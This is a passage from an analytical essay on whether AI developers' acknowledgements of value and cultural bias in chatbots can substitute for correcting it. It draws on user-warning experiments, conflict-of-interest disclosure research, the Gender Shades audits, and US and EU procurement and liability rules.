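In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot defended the view held by most academic economists. When the warnings reduced its influence, people kept beliefs that most economists consider wrong. Some of the six questions, such as whether buying American goods makes the country richer, arguably involve values as well as facts. Even so, people who had read a warning were less open to correction on subjects where most experts shared the chatbot's position.

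This also did not depend on the chatbot having the bias described. Republicans and Democrats talked to the same model with the same instructions, and each group read that it leaned toward the other party. Both groups discounted what it told them. At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that research on the direction of such biases was still inconclusive. So people were giving less weight to everything the chatbot told them, because of a claim about its training that they could not check, rather than detecting slanted passages and correcting for them.

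This makes "influence remaining" an incomplete measure of success. A good warning would lead people to discount an answer by about as much as it is slanted, and to trust the rest. If the woman asks about her notice period, the cost of moving and her duty to her parents, only the answer about her parents needs much discounting for individualism. None of these experiments tested whether warned people could discount one part of an answer and trust another.

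The loss of trust also spread beyond the conversation. After the strongest American warning, people trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less (by 0.10 standard deviations) and were less willing to let one challenge their opinions again (by 0.20). In Britain, people who knew the chatbot's purpose found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. Whether losing trust is harmful depends on whether the trust was deserved. A campaign that hides its purpose has little reason to complain, but an accurate source of information would become less useful if people trusted it less.

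The loss was limited, however, and people who had read the strongest warning still moved nearly three-quarters as far toward the economists' view. A developer also can't justify hiding a real bias by saying that disclosure would reduce users' trust, because that trust would depend on their not knowing about the bias. The better response is a precise warning that lists the topics where the developer has found a bias and those where it has looked and found none.

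### Warnings about cultural values

The evidence so far concerns politics, social issues and flattery. One experiment comes closer to testing an acknowledgement of cultural bias. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts on subjects such as their favourite food or holiday, while an AI suggested wording. To describe the AI's values, the researchers asked GPT-4o 15 World Values Survey questions at least ten times each, then showed some participants a bar chart of its answers on social matters, trust, security and religion.

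The study had four groups of 34 to 40 people. One saw no chart of the AI's values, another saw the chart before doing anything else, and a third saw it after answering the same questions as the AI. The fourth saw the AI's answers next to their own. Reliance on the AI was measured as the share of the final text that came from it, and seeing the AI's values reduced this by an average of 20%. Both Indians and Americans who saw the AI's values relied on it less than people in their country who had seen no chart.

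In Gao and colleagues' study, people's writing became more distinctive only when they saw the AI's values without their own beside them. The researchers had expected the side-by-side comparison to work best, because it shows people exactly where they and the AI differ. So more detail may not always make an acknowledgement more effective.

The result is encouraging for directional acknowledgements, because the chart showed people the AI's position on particular questions instead of giving a general caution. But Gao and colleagues measured how much of the AI's text people kept, and people can keep less of a text and still have their opinions affected just as much, as happened to the writers in Williams-Ceci's experiment who rejected every suggestion. Most of the suggestions in Gao and colleagues' study were also neutral on the values in the chart, so participants seem to have cut back on the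 AI's help in general, much as the Americans discounted what the chatbot said about economics. That does little harm to someone writing about a family festival, and may improve the text, but someone who needs advice benefits from using less of it only if she drops the biased parts.

Warnings about culture would be most useful if the people furthest from a model's values were also the most affected by it. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that they are, though it tested no warning. In the study, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote to a boss in their own language to ask a favour, disagree or refuse a task. Each person wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft available, and one with an indirect, apologetic draft available. Before sending each email, they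 had to confirm that they really wanted their boss to get it.

Without a draft, the Japanese participants wrote more politely and apologised more than the Americans. With a draft, both groups moved toward its style, the Japanese most with the direct draft and the Americans most with the indirect one. Part of this is unsurprising, because a draft that already matches someone's style can't change it much. The researchers had also picked drafts that differed as much as possible. But the result shows that people don't automatically edit out a foreign style, even in an email to their boss. Because both groups were affected, a model with Japanese habits would need a warning for Americans.

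Style differs from values, and neither study measured what people decided to do. In a better test for the Jakarta case, researchers would give Indonesian adults advice on family dilemmas from a model with a measured individualist bias. Some participants would see no warning, some would see OpenAI's sentence about Western views, and some would see a statement that the model tends to put individual choice ahead of family obligations. The researchers would then compare what participants planned to do and check whether they still trusted the parts of the advice unrelated to the bias.

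The test should also include a caveat that the model writes in its answer, since every warning in these experiments came from outside the conversation or appeared above it. If the caveat included a question about what the woman's parents and brother stand to lose, it would partly correct the advice. If that caveat worked, the researchers would need another group to find out whether the warning or the changed advice was responsible.

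## What an acknowledgement does to the developer

Warnings leave much of a model's influence in place, so users depend on the developer to reduce the bias itself. Acknowledging the bias could change how hard the developer tries. A company that has told the public about a Western skew may feel obliged to reduce it, or may feel that telling people was enough. Researchers have mostly studied this outside AI, among restaurants, appliance makers and advisers in laboratory experiments, although one study followed companies that sold face analysis software.

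### Worse advice after a disclosure

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) provides the best-known evidence that admitting a bias can make it worse. It studies conflicts of interest, which arise when professionals have a personal reason to give bad advice. A doctor has one if she prescribes a drug whose manufacturer pays her, and the usual remedy is to make her tell her patients.

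The researchers assigned 147 students to be either advisers or estimators. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, worth $10.01 to $27.06, after seeing each one for ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that every value lay between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggestion for an estimator. An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth, less for a bigger error, and nothing if the guess was off by more than $5.

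Some advisers also earned money when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more the further the estimator overshot, from $1 for an overestimate of 50 cents to $5.50 for one of more than $5. About half of these advisers had a note in large bold type under their suggestion, telling the estimator how they earned their money. Cain's thesis, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, has the full results:

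| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

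Advisers with a conflict of interest gave advice $3.32 above their own private estimates when the estimator didn't know about the conflict, and $7.10 above them when the estimator did. Estimators who read a note disclosing the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more than those who saw no note, but the advice they received was $4 higher. They made bigger errors and earned about a fifth less, though the drop in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

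The experiment was flawed because most people undervalued the jars, which were worth $18.16 on average, so exaggerated advice sometimes pushed a guess toward the truth. The average guess after a disclosure was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further out. Cain and the same colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses, whose sale prices participants could judge fairly well. Advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand, and each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers with a conflict exaggerated by $31,351 without a disclosure and by $51,562 with one. Estimators' earnings fell from $1.37 to 87 cents a house with disclosure, and this time the fall was statistically significant.

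### Feeling licensed, or shouting louder

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers expect a warned audience to discount what they say, so they raise their suggestions to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Both explanations predict higher suggestions, so the coin-jar experiment couldn't distinguish between them. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a follow-up by the same researchers, examined each mechanism. In one part, described in *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), people imagined earning a $50 bonus if someone overestimated the number of jelly beans in a jar. They thought it less unethical to exaggerate if the other person knew about the bonus. This supports the idea that disclosure makes people feel licensed to exaggerate,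 but it doesn't show how much that attitude changes what they do when real money is at stake.

Moral licensing is also the name of a broader theory that people who have done something good feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. It has replicated poorly. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, reran a random selection of licensing experiments online, with samples two and a half times the original size. The team included Don Moore, who had worked on the coin jars. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but in only 8% of the 25 findings in the reruns. In another 20%, people who had done something good went on to behave better.

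Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, think that moving experiments online explains many of the failures. They combined 115 experiments and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Licensing was fairly strong when other people could see what participants did (0.51 standard deviations) and absent when nobody could (-0.01). They think people who have built up a good reputation feel able to risk damaging it slightly. A developer acknowledges a bias in public, which might build up such a reputation, but decides in private how much to spend on correcting it. It is therefore hard to say which result applies.

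Neither project settles what happened with the coin jars, because the researchers had imposed the disclosure and so the advisers hadn't done anything good. If anything eased their consciences, it was knowing that the other person had been warned. The coin-jar result has also held up in a different task, though Loewenstein worked on that study too. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) showed 97 advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them how many were filled in, while the people they advised could see only nine dots. Advisers earned $5 if the other person guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Their suggestions were 29 dots too high on average without a disclosure and 92 too high with one.

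The result depends on the setting. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reminds advisers of the norms they think apply, so it can reduce bias where the norm is to put clients first and increase it where people expect advisers to look after themselves. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, let clients rate their advisers in another coin-jar experiment. Concern for their ratings restrained advisers only when they had not disclosed the conflict. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results are mixed, and argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

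### Is a developer like an adviser with a conflict?

Strategic exaggeration makes sense only for someone who profits when the audience follows the advice. OpenAI earns nothing extra if the woman in Jakarta moves away from her family, so it has no reason to make its next model more individualist to overcome her caution. The house experiment offers some support for this. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested almost the same amount on average with a disclosure ($204,640) as without one ($204,331). However, those advisers had no bias to admit. A closer test would use advisers who disclose a bias they gain nothing from, and none of these experiments did.

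Some value biases could benefit the developer. A company might favour the values of its richest customers, or an owner with political ambitions might want a chatbot that wins people over. If users discounted the chatbot's answers after an acknowledgement, such an owner would have the same reason as the coin-jar advisers to increase the bias.

A developer that leaves an inherited bias alone mostly gains the money and effort it saves. These savings tempt it to neglect the bias, and licensing could add to that temptation. Staff may turn to other work because they feel that users know about the skew, much as Sara Ahmed's interviewee described people "doing the document" instead of the work. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people feel licensed mainly when they couldn't have avoided a conflict of interest. If they are right, a developer that sees a Western skew as the inevitable result of the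 available text is more likely to relax after admitting it than one that chose its model's values.

Still, licensing is a feeling that one person has about another, and a company is made up of many people. Those who decide which training text to buy may never meet the employee who writes a help page, or even know that the page exists. An adviser in the laboratory disclosed the conflict with every suggestion, whereas a developer can publish a sentence once and forget about it. I expect both differences to weaken any licensing effect, but they also make an acknowledgement less likely to prompt anyone to act.

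### Avoiding what one would have to admit

In their other two experiments, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers decline the conflict of interest. An adviser could choose to earn $5 if the other person guessed accurately, or $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high. Of the advisers who did not have to disclose their choice, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% of those who had to. Suggestions averaged 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it, and the share of people who guessed accurately rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who declined the conflict gave an ethical reason.

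The third experiment, with 248 alumni of an American university as advisers, produced the same pattern. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory. Those who accepted it inflated their suggestions about as much in both groups, by 144 and 146 dots. Disclosure therefore helped only by leading fewer advisers to accept the conflict in the first place.

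The timing of an acknowledgement therefore matters. If a developer discovers a skew in a finished model and mentions it on a help page, the acknowledgement comes too late to affect the choices that went into that model. A developer that commits before training to publish the next model's results on family dilemmas is closer to the advisers who avoided the conflict. But avoiding a bias is much harder than declining a payment. The advisers only had to pick the other option, while a developer might spend months on a correction that doesn't work.

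A third group of 85 advisers in the last experiment could choose whether to disclose. Only 20 accepted the conflict of interest, and all 65 who turned it down said so. Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well as compulsory disclosure, but the researchers had made sure that people knew when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Outside the laboratory, people often don't notice when information is withheld. Film studios sometimes don't show critics a bad film before its release, and Loewenstein and colleagues report that such films initially do better than films that critics have seen and panned. A developer that publishes nothing about its model's cultural values may likewise look better than one that publishes a poor result.

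### Labels that change the seller

Loewenstein and colleagues reviewed research on compulsory disclosure and found that it often changes disclosers more than readers. They call this the telltale heart effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story about a murderer who confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart. Calorie labels, for instance, have had little or no effect on what most diners order. But researchers who compared five fast-food chains in areas with labelling laws to four chains elsewhere found that the chains with labels had added more healthy main dishes.

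Makers of household appliances seem to have reacted similarly. The evidence that buyers respond to energy labels is fairly weak, but after the European Union introduced them, manufacturers improved some products so much that regulators had to add A+ and A++ above the original top grade.

This is encouraging for value bias, since users respond weakly to most acknowledgements too. A developer might reduce a bias because it feels guilty, or because it overestimates how many people will notice. But Loewenstein and colleagues wonder whether the effect lasts once sellers learn that customers aren't paying attention, and OpenAI can find that out by counting the visitors to its help page. The improvement can also be partly cosmetic. Average calories in main dishes changed no differently at the chains with labels than at those without, presumably because the most fattening dishes at the labelled chains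 had become more fattening. Similarly, a chatbot could become balanced on the family dilemmas in a published test but stay just as individualist about marriage or religion.

Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of disclosure that works through customers. When Los Angeles restaurants displayed grade cards from inspectors, diners' choices changed and restaurants improved their hygiene. Compulsory display was more effective than voluntary display. But the grades also led inspectors to distort their scores, and researchers disagree about whether fewer diners fell ill.

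### Naming companies in public

The closest precedent in AI is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They sent the results privately to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++, and about seven weeks later the results became public with the companies' names attached. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added two companies. For each product, the table shows the gap in error rates between the group it did worst on and the group it did best on.

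| Product | In the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within about seven months. These versions had error rates for darker-skinned women that were between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower. Overall error rates also fell, so the companies did not have to sacrifice accuracy for other groups. Amazon's product still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

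The publicity seems to have worked, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may have been improving just as quickly. The named companies could also have tuned their software to this kind of photograph. Fixing one task doesn't fix others. When a US government institute tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, it found they were 10 to 100 times more likely to mistake one person for another if the faces were Asian or African American than if they were white.

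*Actionable Auditing* is evidence about how companies respond when outsiders find and announce a fault. The companies had no chance to describe the fault vaguely themselves first. They also had a clear target, because everyone agrees that software should not misclassify women with dark skin. But a developer that wants to reduce a Western skew must first decide what the target is, such as how much individualism is right for a user in Jakarta.

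### What separates the cases

The record is mixed because these disclosures differ in what they reveal, who checks them and what the audience can do about them.

| Case | Comparable measure | Who measured it | What the audience could do | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars and houses | No | Nobody | Discount the advice | Worse advice |
| Calorie labels | Yes | The chains | Order something else | More healthy dishes, no clear change in average calories |
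| Hygiene grades | Yes | Health inspectors | Eat elsewhere | Better hygiene |
| Gender Shades | Yes | Outside researchers | Buy elsewhere, press for laws | Smaller gaps in error rates |
| OpenAI's sentence on Western views | No | Unknown | Discount the advice | Unknown |

Not all of these features are necessary. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers avoided conflicts without an outside auditor, and the fast-food chains changed their menus even though few customers cared. But where companies clearly reduced a fault, someone outside the company had measured it in a way that allowed comparison.

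A measure that can be compared across models gives a company a score to improve and competitors' scores to beat. OpenAI's description, "skewed towards Western views", gives it neither, because the description would stay true if the company halved or doubled the skew, and readers couldn't tell from it that anything had changed.

An outside auditor matters because companies can choose methods that make their own results look better. IBM reported that its new software misclassified 3.46% of darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. The figures differ because IBM counted only the answers in which the software was at least 99% confident. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) also recommends involving outsiders in disclosure. New York City requires an independent audit of some hiring software.

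No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether a chatbot developer that acknowledges a value bias then corrects more or less of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported better scores for political bias in newer models, but each company designed its own test, and the US government was campaigning against "woke AI" at the time. Even a link between acknowledging and correcting would be hard to interpret, since a developer that cares about a bias is more likely to do both. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring many biases in several companies' models, then publishing a random half of the results immediately and the rest a year later. If the biases published first shrank faster during that year, publication would be the likely cause.

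The audience may be the hardest part to supply. A diner can walk to a cleaner restaurant, but the woman in Jakarta can't tell from a single answer which chatbot leans less. Organisations that act for many people have more power. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a US rule that makes employers tell workers about hazardous chemicals, and the rule seems to have more effect where a union can interpret the information. A counselling service, a consumer group or an Indonesian ministry could do the same for chatbot users. The counselling service could also switch to a rival model if someone had tested the models on the same dilemmas.

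## Where the law accepts disclosure and where it requires correction

The US government buys a great deal of software and can refuse to buy a particular model, so it can act on an acknowledgement of bias more easily than most readers can. In July 2025, President Trump used this buying power in Executive Order 14319 (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Federal Register, 2025). The order lets a developer meet one of its duties about value bias just by disclosing it.

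### Disclosing a bias to a government buyer

The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

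Suppose a developer sells an agency a chatbot whose system prompt favours free-market solutions. The developer can delete that instruction, or leave it in and let users see it. The order allows vendors to be transparent by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, test results or similar documents. But a separate sentence requires models to be neutral tools and makes no exception for biases that users can see, so an agency might still reject the chatbot. Disclosure also can't satisfy the first principle, because a false answer is still false after the vendor admits to it.

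The ban on encoded judgments covers only what a developer does intentionally. If a Western skew came from an imbalance in the training text, it wasn't intentional, and finding it later probably doesn't change that. Oddly, a developer must then disclose values it chose and could defend, but not a bias it never intended. This makes sense if the aim is to stop companies from imposing their views on the government, but less sense if the aim is to protect users, since an inherited bias affects them just as much as a chosen one.

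The order also gives private individuals no right to sue. A citizen who gets slanted advice from an agency's chatbot can complain, but only the agency can enforce the contract.

### What vendors have to hand over

The details are in memo M-26-04, which the director of the White House budget office issued in December 2025. In it, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, lists four things that agencies must request from every vendor of a language model:

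- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model card, system card or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

This minimum is low because the memo doesn't require a test of the model's values. Cards often include test results, but one with a generic acknowledgement could be enough. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the system prompt, the content filters, and the results of bias tests such as paired political prompts, the method Anthropic uses. It may ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. Vought suggests that models serving the public may need this extra scrutiny.

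These documents go to the agency, but the order's exception is for judgments that the end user can readily find. An agency that files the system prompt in its purchasing department has not informed the employee or member of the public who types the question.

Disclosure also doesn't end the vendor's obligations. Agencies must make the documentation a condition of payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The vendor then pays for removing the model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless the budget director extends it.

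### From disclosure toward correction

Some agencies have gone further than the order. In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued a contract clause, attached to its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), that bars a model's default answers from promoting or disadvantaging "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for systematic bias and, if the department finds a material case, fix it at no extra cost. The duty to fix bias doesn't depend on intent, so it would also cover inherited bias. It is unclear whether putting the individual before the family counts as a "viewpoint", but the department could cite that wording if it wanted to object.

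The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies, proposed strict terms and then relaxed them. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), banned intentional ideological judgments, with no exception for disclosed ones, and entitled the government to ask for documentation of known biases. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the June version listed training data selection, fine-tuning and system prompts as ways of intentionally embedding a judgment. Including data selection would have weakened the distinction between chosen and inherited bias, because every developer selects its training data.

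Vendors and civil liberties groups objected. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that contractors cannot guarantee the neutrality of models they don't control. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and three other groups called the requirement technically infeasible. They added that because nobody had defined "objectivity" or "ideological neutrality", an administration could use the government's tests to push developers toward its politics.

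GSA dropped most of the disputed language from its AI contract clause. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritise accuracy and objectivity. They must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases bias. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It doesn't apply to models a contractor uses only internally, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

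The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation as saying that this phrase "could mean very different things to different people". The Pentagon has kept the original principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that an October memo made compliance mandatory and gave contracting staff template wording that they can adapt to each purchase.

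The critics are right that disclosure has an advantage, because a government can require a vendor to reveal its system prompt without deciding what neutrality is, which it would have to do to require correction. If the standard is vague, the vendor's safest course is to guess what the current officials want. This is a reason to define a bias precisely before ordering anyone to remove it, for example as a measured gap on a published set of dilemmas. It would be a reason to rely on disclosure alone only if nobody could write such a definition.

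### When a warning can't make a product safe

Product liability law decides when a manufacturer must pay for injuries that its product caused. Here warnings count for much less.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that go on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product and that its developer is a manufacturer. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

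Courts take labels and instructions into account when they judge whether a product is defective. However, recital 31, one of the explanatory passages that guide how courts read the directive, rules out warnings as a complete defence. A manufacturer can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". It must also allow for mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating, since these count as foreseeable use. Nor can it use contract terms to exclude its liability. A clear warning can still help the manufacturer, because a court might reduce the compensation if the user negligently ignored it.

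An acknowledgement could even weaken a developer's position. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. A developer that has described the defect on its own website can't argue this. But staying silent wouldn't make the defence work, because courts consider what anyone could have discovered, and researchers have published extensively on value bias.

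American courts often approach the question through the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that has no force until a court adopts it. Under section 2, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm, and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Comment l to that section, quoted in *Remove Child Before Washing* (Moore and Lewis, 2021), requires a manufacturer to design a risk out of its product if it reasonably can. A warning that leaves much of the risk in place is not enough. If there is no reasonable alternative design, a good warning will normally do.

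Moore and Lewis illustrate this with a circular saw. No design can make a saw harmless, since it has to cut, but a guard can cover most of the blade. The warning is for the part that must stay exposed, and a manufacturer would be unwise to replace the guard with a warning sticker.

### Working out what is reasonable

Geistfeld (1997), in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, compares the cost of a safety feature with the damage it prevents. Suppose a product has a one in a hundred chance of causing $1,000 of damage, which is an expected $10 of damage for each product sold. A safety feature that removes the risk for $5 is therefore worth adding, but a customer who doesn't know about the risk may prefer a rival product that is $5 cheaper without the feature.

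Even when a warning reduces the expected damage, a safety feature may still be worth its cost. If a free warning prevented half of the injuries, the expected damage would fall from $10 to $5, and a $3 feature that prevented the rest would still be worth buying. In the British experiment, the fullest disclosure removed half of a chatbot's influence, which suggests that most warnings about AI would be less effective than that.

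Geistfeld calls risks "unavoidable" if they remain when a product is properly designed, made and used. Residual bias corresponds closely to these risks, and to the risk left for a warning to cover in Scanlon's waste case.

Some American courts let a warning cover more than that. Comment j of the previous Restatement lets a seller assume that customers will read and follow a warning, so a product that is safe when people follow its warning is not defective. Moore and Lewis describe a case in which a woman sued a jet ski maker. A federal appeals court, applying South Carolina law, held that an adequate warning defeated her claim about the jet ski's design. They point out that the court never mentioned that South Carolina's supreme court had already adopted the newer Restatement's test for designs.

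Comment j relies on the assumption that people heed warnings. That was already doubtful for product manuals, since Moore and Lewis note that customers tend to disregard them. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment with flattery labels suggests that the assumption is even weaker for chatbots. It's also unclear how a user would follow a warning about value bias.

### Harms outside product liability

Most value bias falls outside these rules, even when its effects are serious. The EU directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. The Restatement similarly covers harm to people and property.

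If the Jakarta family lived in Lisbon, and the woman took the job on the chatbot's advice and fell out with her parents, her estrangement would not be damage under the directive. Her brother's lost schooling would not count either, because it is a financial and educational loss. If the quarrel made her ill, she might have a claim, because personal injury includes psychological harm that doctors recognise and certify. She would still have to persuade a court that the advice was unsafe and caused her illness.

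Another obstacle is that the directive treats software, but not information, as a product, so its rules don't apply to the content of an e-book, for example. A chatbot is software that produces information, and the directive doesn't settle how to classify one-sided advice from it. A court might see the advice as a fault in how the software works, or as information, like the content of a bad self-help book.

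Product liability is useful here mainly as a model. Lawmakers and judges have spent decades deciding when a manufacturer may warn people about a danger instead of removing it, and their reasoning doesn't depend on the harm being physical. If a warning can't excuse a manufacturer for leaving off a blade guard, we need a reason why it should excuse a developer for leaving a bias uncorrected. People disagree more about families than about physical injuries, which may affect which changes count as corrections but doesn't show that a warning works any better.

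### Design first, information last

The EU's AI Act covers some harms that product liability leaves out, including discrimination and violations of fundamental rights. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, mark exams or assess whether people can repay loans.

Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk system to first eliminate or reduce its dangers through design, as far as technically feasible. The developer must then add controls for the dangers it can't eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable, so disclosing an unacceptable bias accurately doesn't allow a developer to sell the system. However, Article 9 covers only risks that a developer can reasonably reduce through design or information.

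Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also suit the place and setting where the system will operate, as far as the system's purpose requires. Under Article 13, the instructions for deployers must describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups.

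A value bias could fall under these rules if it affected a decision they cover. Suppose an employer uses a model to score written job applications, and the model prefers candidates who describe personal achievements to those who credit their team. If this put applicants from some ethnic groups at a disadvantage, the developer would have to reduce the bias, not just mention it in the instructions. This duty does not apply to a general chatbot that gives the same applicants advice about their parents, because it is not a high-risk system.

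The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as machinery, that already have their own safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

General chatbots do have to meet Article 50, which has applied since August 2026. It requires developers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. A developer can fully discharge this duty by stating "You are talking to an AI", without disclosing whether the model leans toward Sweden's values or Jordan's. This statement does not reduce the developer's other duties under the Act. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that such a label had no measurable effect on how far a chatbot changed people's opinions.

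Developers of general-purpose models must also document their training data, including any methods they used to detect biases. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office if it asks, but they don't have to publish it.

### An audit that nobody has to act on

New York City went furthest in relying on publication. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that they use the tools.

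The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/50 = 0.6. Under a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of a problem. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6, keep using the tool and still comply with that law. Other laws forbid discrimination in hiring, and the published figure might help a rejected applicant sue, which gives employers a reason not to publish it.

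Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether it covers their software. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law.

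Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them and published no audit. Those employers would have had little reason to fear enforcement. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

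The New York rule improves on OpenAI's sentence about Western views by requiring an outside auditor and a number that people can compare. The poor response suggests that these are not enough if each company decides whether the rule applies to it and nobody checks. A law requiring developers to publish their models' scores on family dilemmas would therefore need to name the products it covered.

### Could the developer reasonably have removed the bias?

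The rules differ in how much a disclosure achieves.

| Rule | What it covers | What disclosure achieves | When correction is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | Intended judgments in models sold to the US government | Meets the transparency requirement | When an agency finds a violation |
| Energy department clause | Systematic bias in a model's default answers | Not enough alone | When the department finds a material bias |
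| Restatement (Third) | Injury and damage to property | Usually enough if no safer design is reasonable | When a safer design is reasonable |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Comes last, after design and controls | As far as technically feasible |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbots | Meets the whole duty | Never |
| Local Law 144 | Some hiring and promotion tools | Meets the duty, along with the audit | Never |

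The Restatement and the high-risk rules suggest a test that would also work for value bias in ordinary chatbots, which is whether the developer could reasonably have removed the bias. If so, acknowledging the bias doesn't replace correcting it. Otherwise, an accurate acknowledgement may be the best the developer can offer, at least to the people who will read it.

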